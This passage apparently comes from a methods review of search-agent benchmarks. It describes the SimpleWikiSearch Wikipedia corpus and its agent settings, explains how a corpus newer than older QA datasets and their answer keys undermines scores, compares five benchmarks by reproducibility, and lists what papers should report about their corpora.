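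Xiong and Zhang offer a newer fixed corpus, SimpleWikiSearch. It contains 7,189,602 articles from the June 2026 English Wikipedia dump, divided into 10,837,506 chunks, and it keeps tables. An agent has three tools to search the collection, open a page and submit an answer. The default search combines keyword and vector results. The agent gets up to 20 rounds per question, with at most five tool calls per round. Xiong and Zhang specify these settings, the tool descriptions and the marking prompt, so other researchers can reproduce the setup.

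Using a newer Wikipedia does not by itement make the corpus match older datasets. HotpotQA lost about a quarter of its development and test questions when KILT moved it to a snapshot less than two years newer than the original, and the June 2026 dump is more than eight years newer than the original. Xiong and Zhang report no coverage check, closed-book scores or updated answer keys for the six datasets they test.

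Low scores are hard to explain. Qwen3.5-9B answered 87.8% of questions correctly on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 40.5% on MuSiQue. Missing facts, outdated reference answers or harder searches could each account for part of the difference. On 27% of the MuSiQue questions, the agent never submitted an answer, often because it ran out of rounds.

| Test | What other researchers can repeat | What makes it less realistic |
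|---|---|---|
| SimpleWikiSearch | The corpus, tools and settings | It covers only Wikipedia, up to June 2026 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | The corpus, with evidence labels | The collection is small and built around the questions |
| CMASS | The corpus, with evidence labels | It keeps only questions that the corpus supports |
| LiveSearchBench | The questions and answers, but not the Google results | The questions follow templates |
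| LiveBrowseComp | The questions, but not the web results | It favours obscure facts with short, stable answers |

Once new models have learned facts from 2025 or 2026, memory will help them answer the questions in the two live tests too, and researchers will have to write new questions.

### What a paper should report about its corpus

- The source, date and size of each corpus, with an identifier for the exact version.
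- What the cleaning removed, how the text was split and how much of each page the system could read.
- The retriever, the number of results per search, the search limit and how often systems reached it.
- The dates of the questions and answer key, and the date when the model's training data end.
- The share of questions answerable under each corpus, how the researchers measured it, and separate scores and refusal rates for both groups.
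- Closed-book and evidence-supplied scores, with the same number of attempts as the main test.
- Which corpus each system used in training and in testing, and whether every system ran on the same ones.
- For live search, the provider, the dates of the test and a saved copy of the results.
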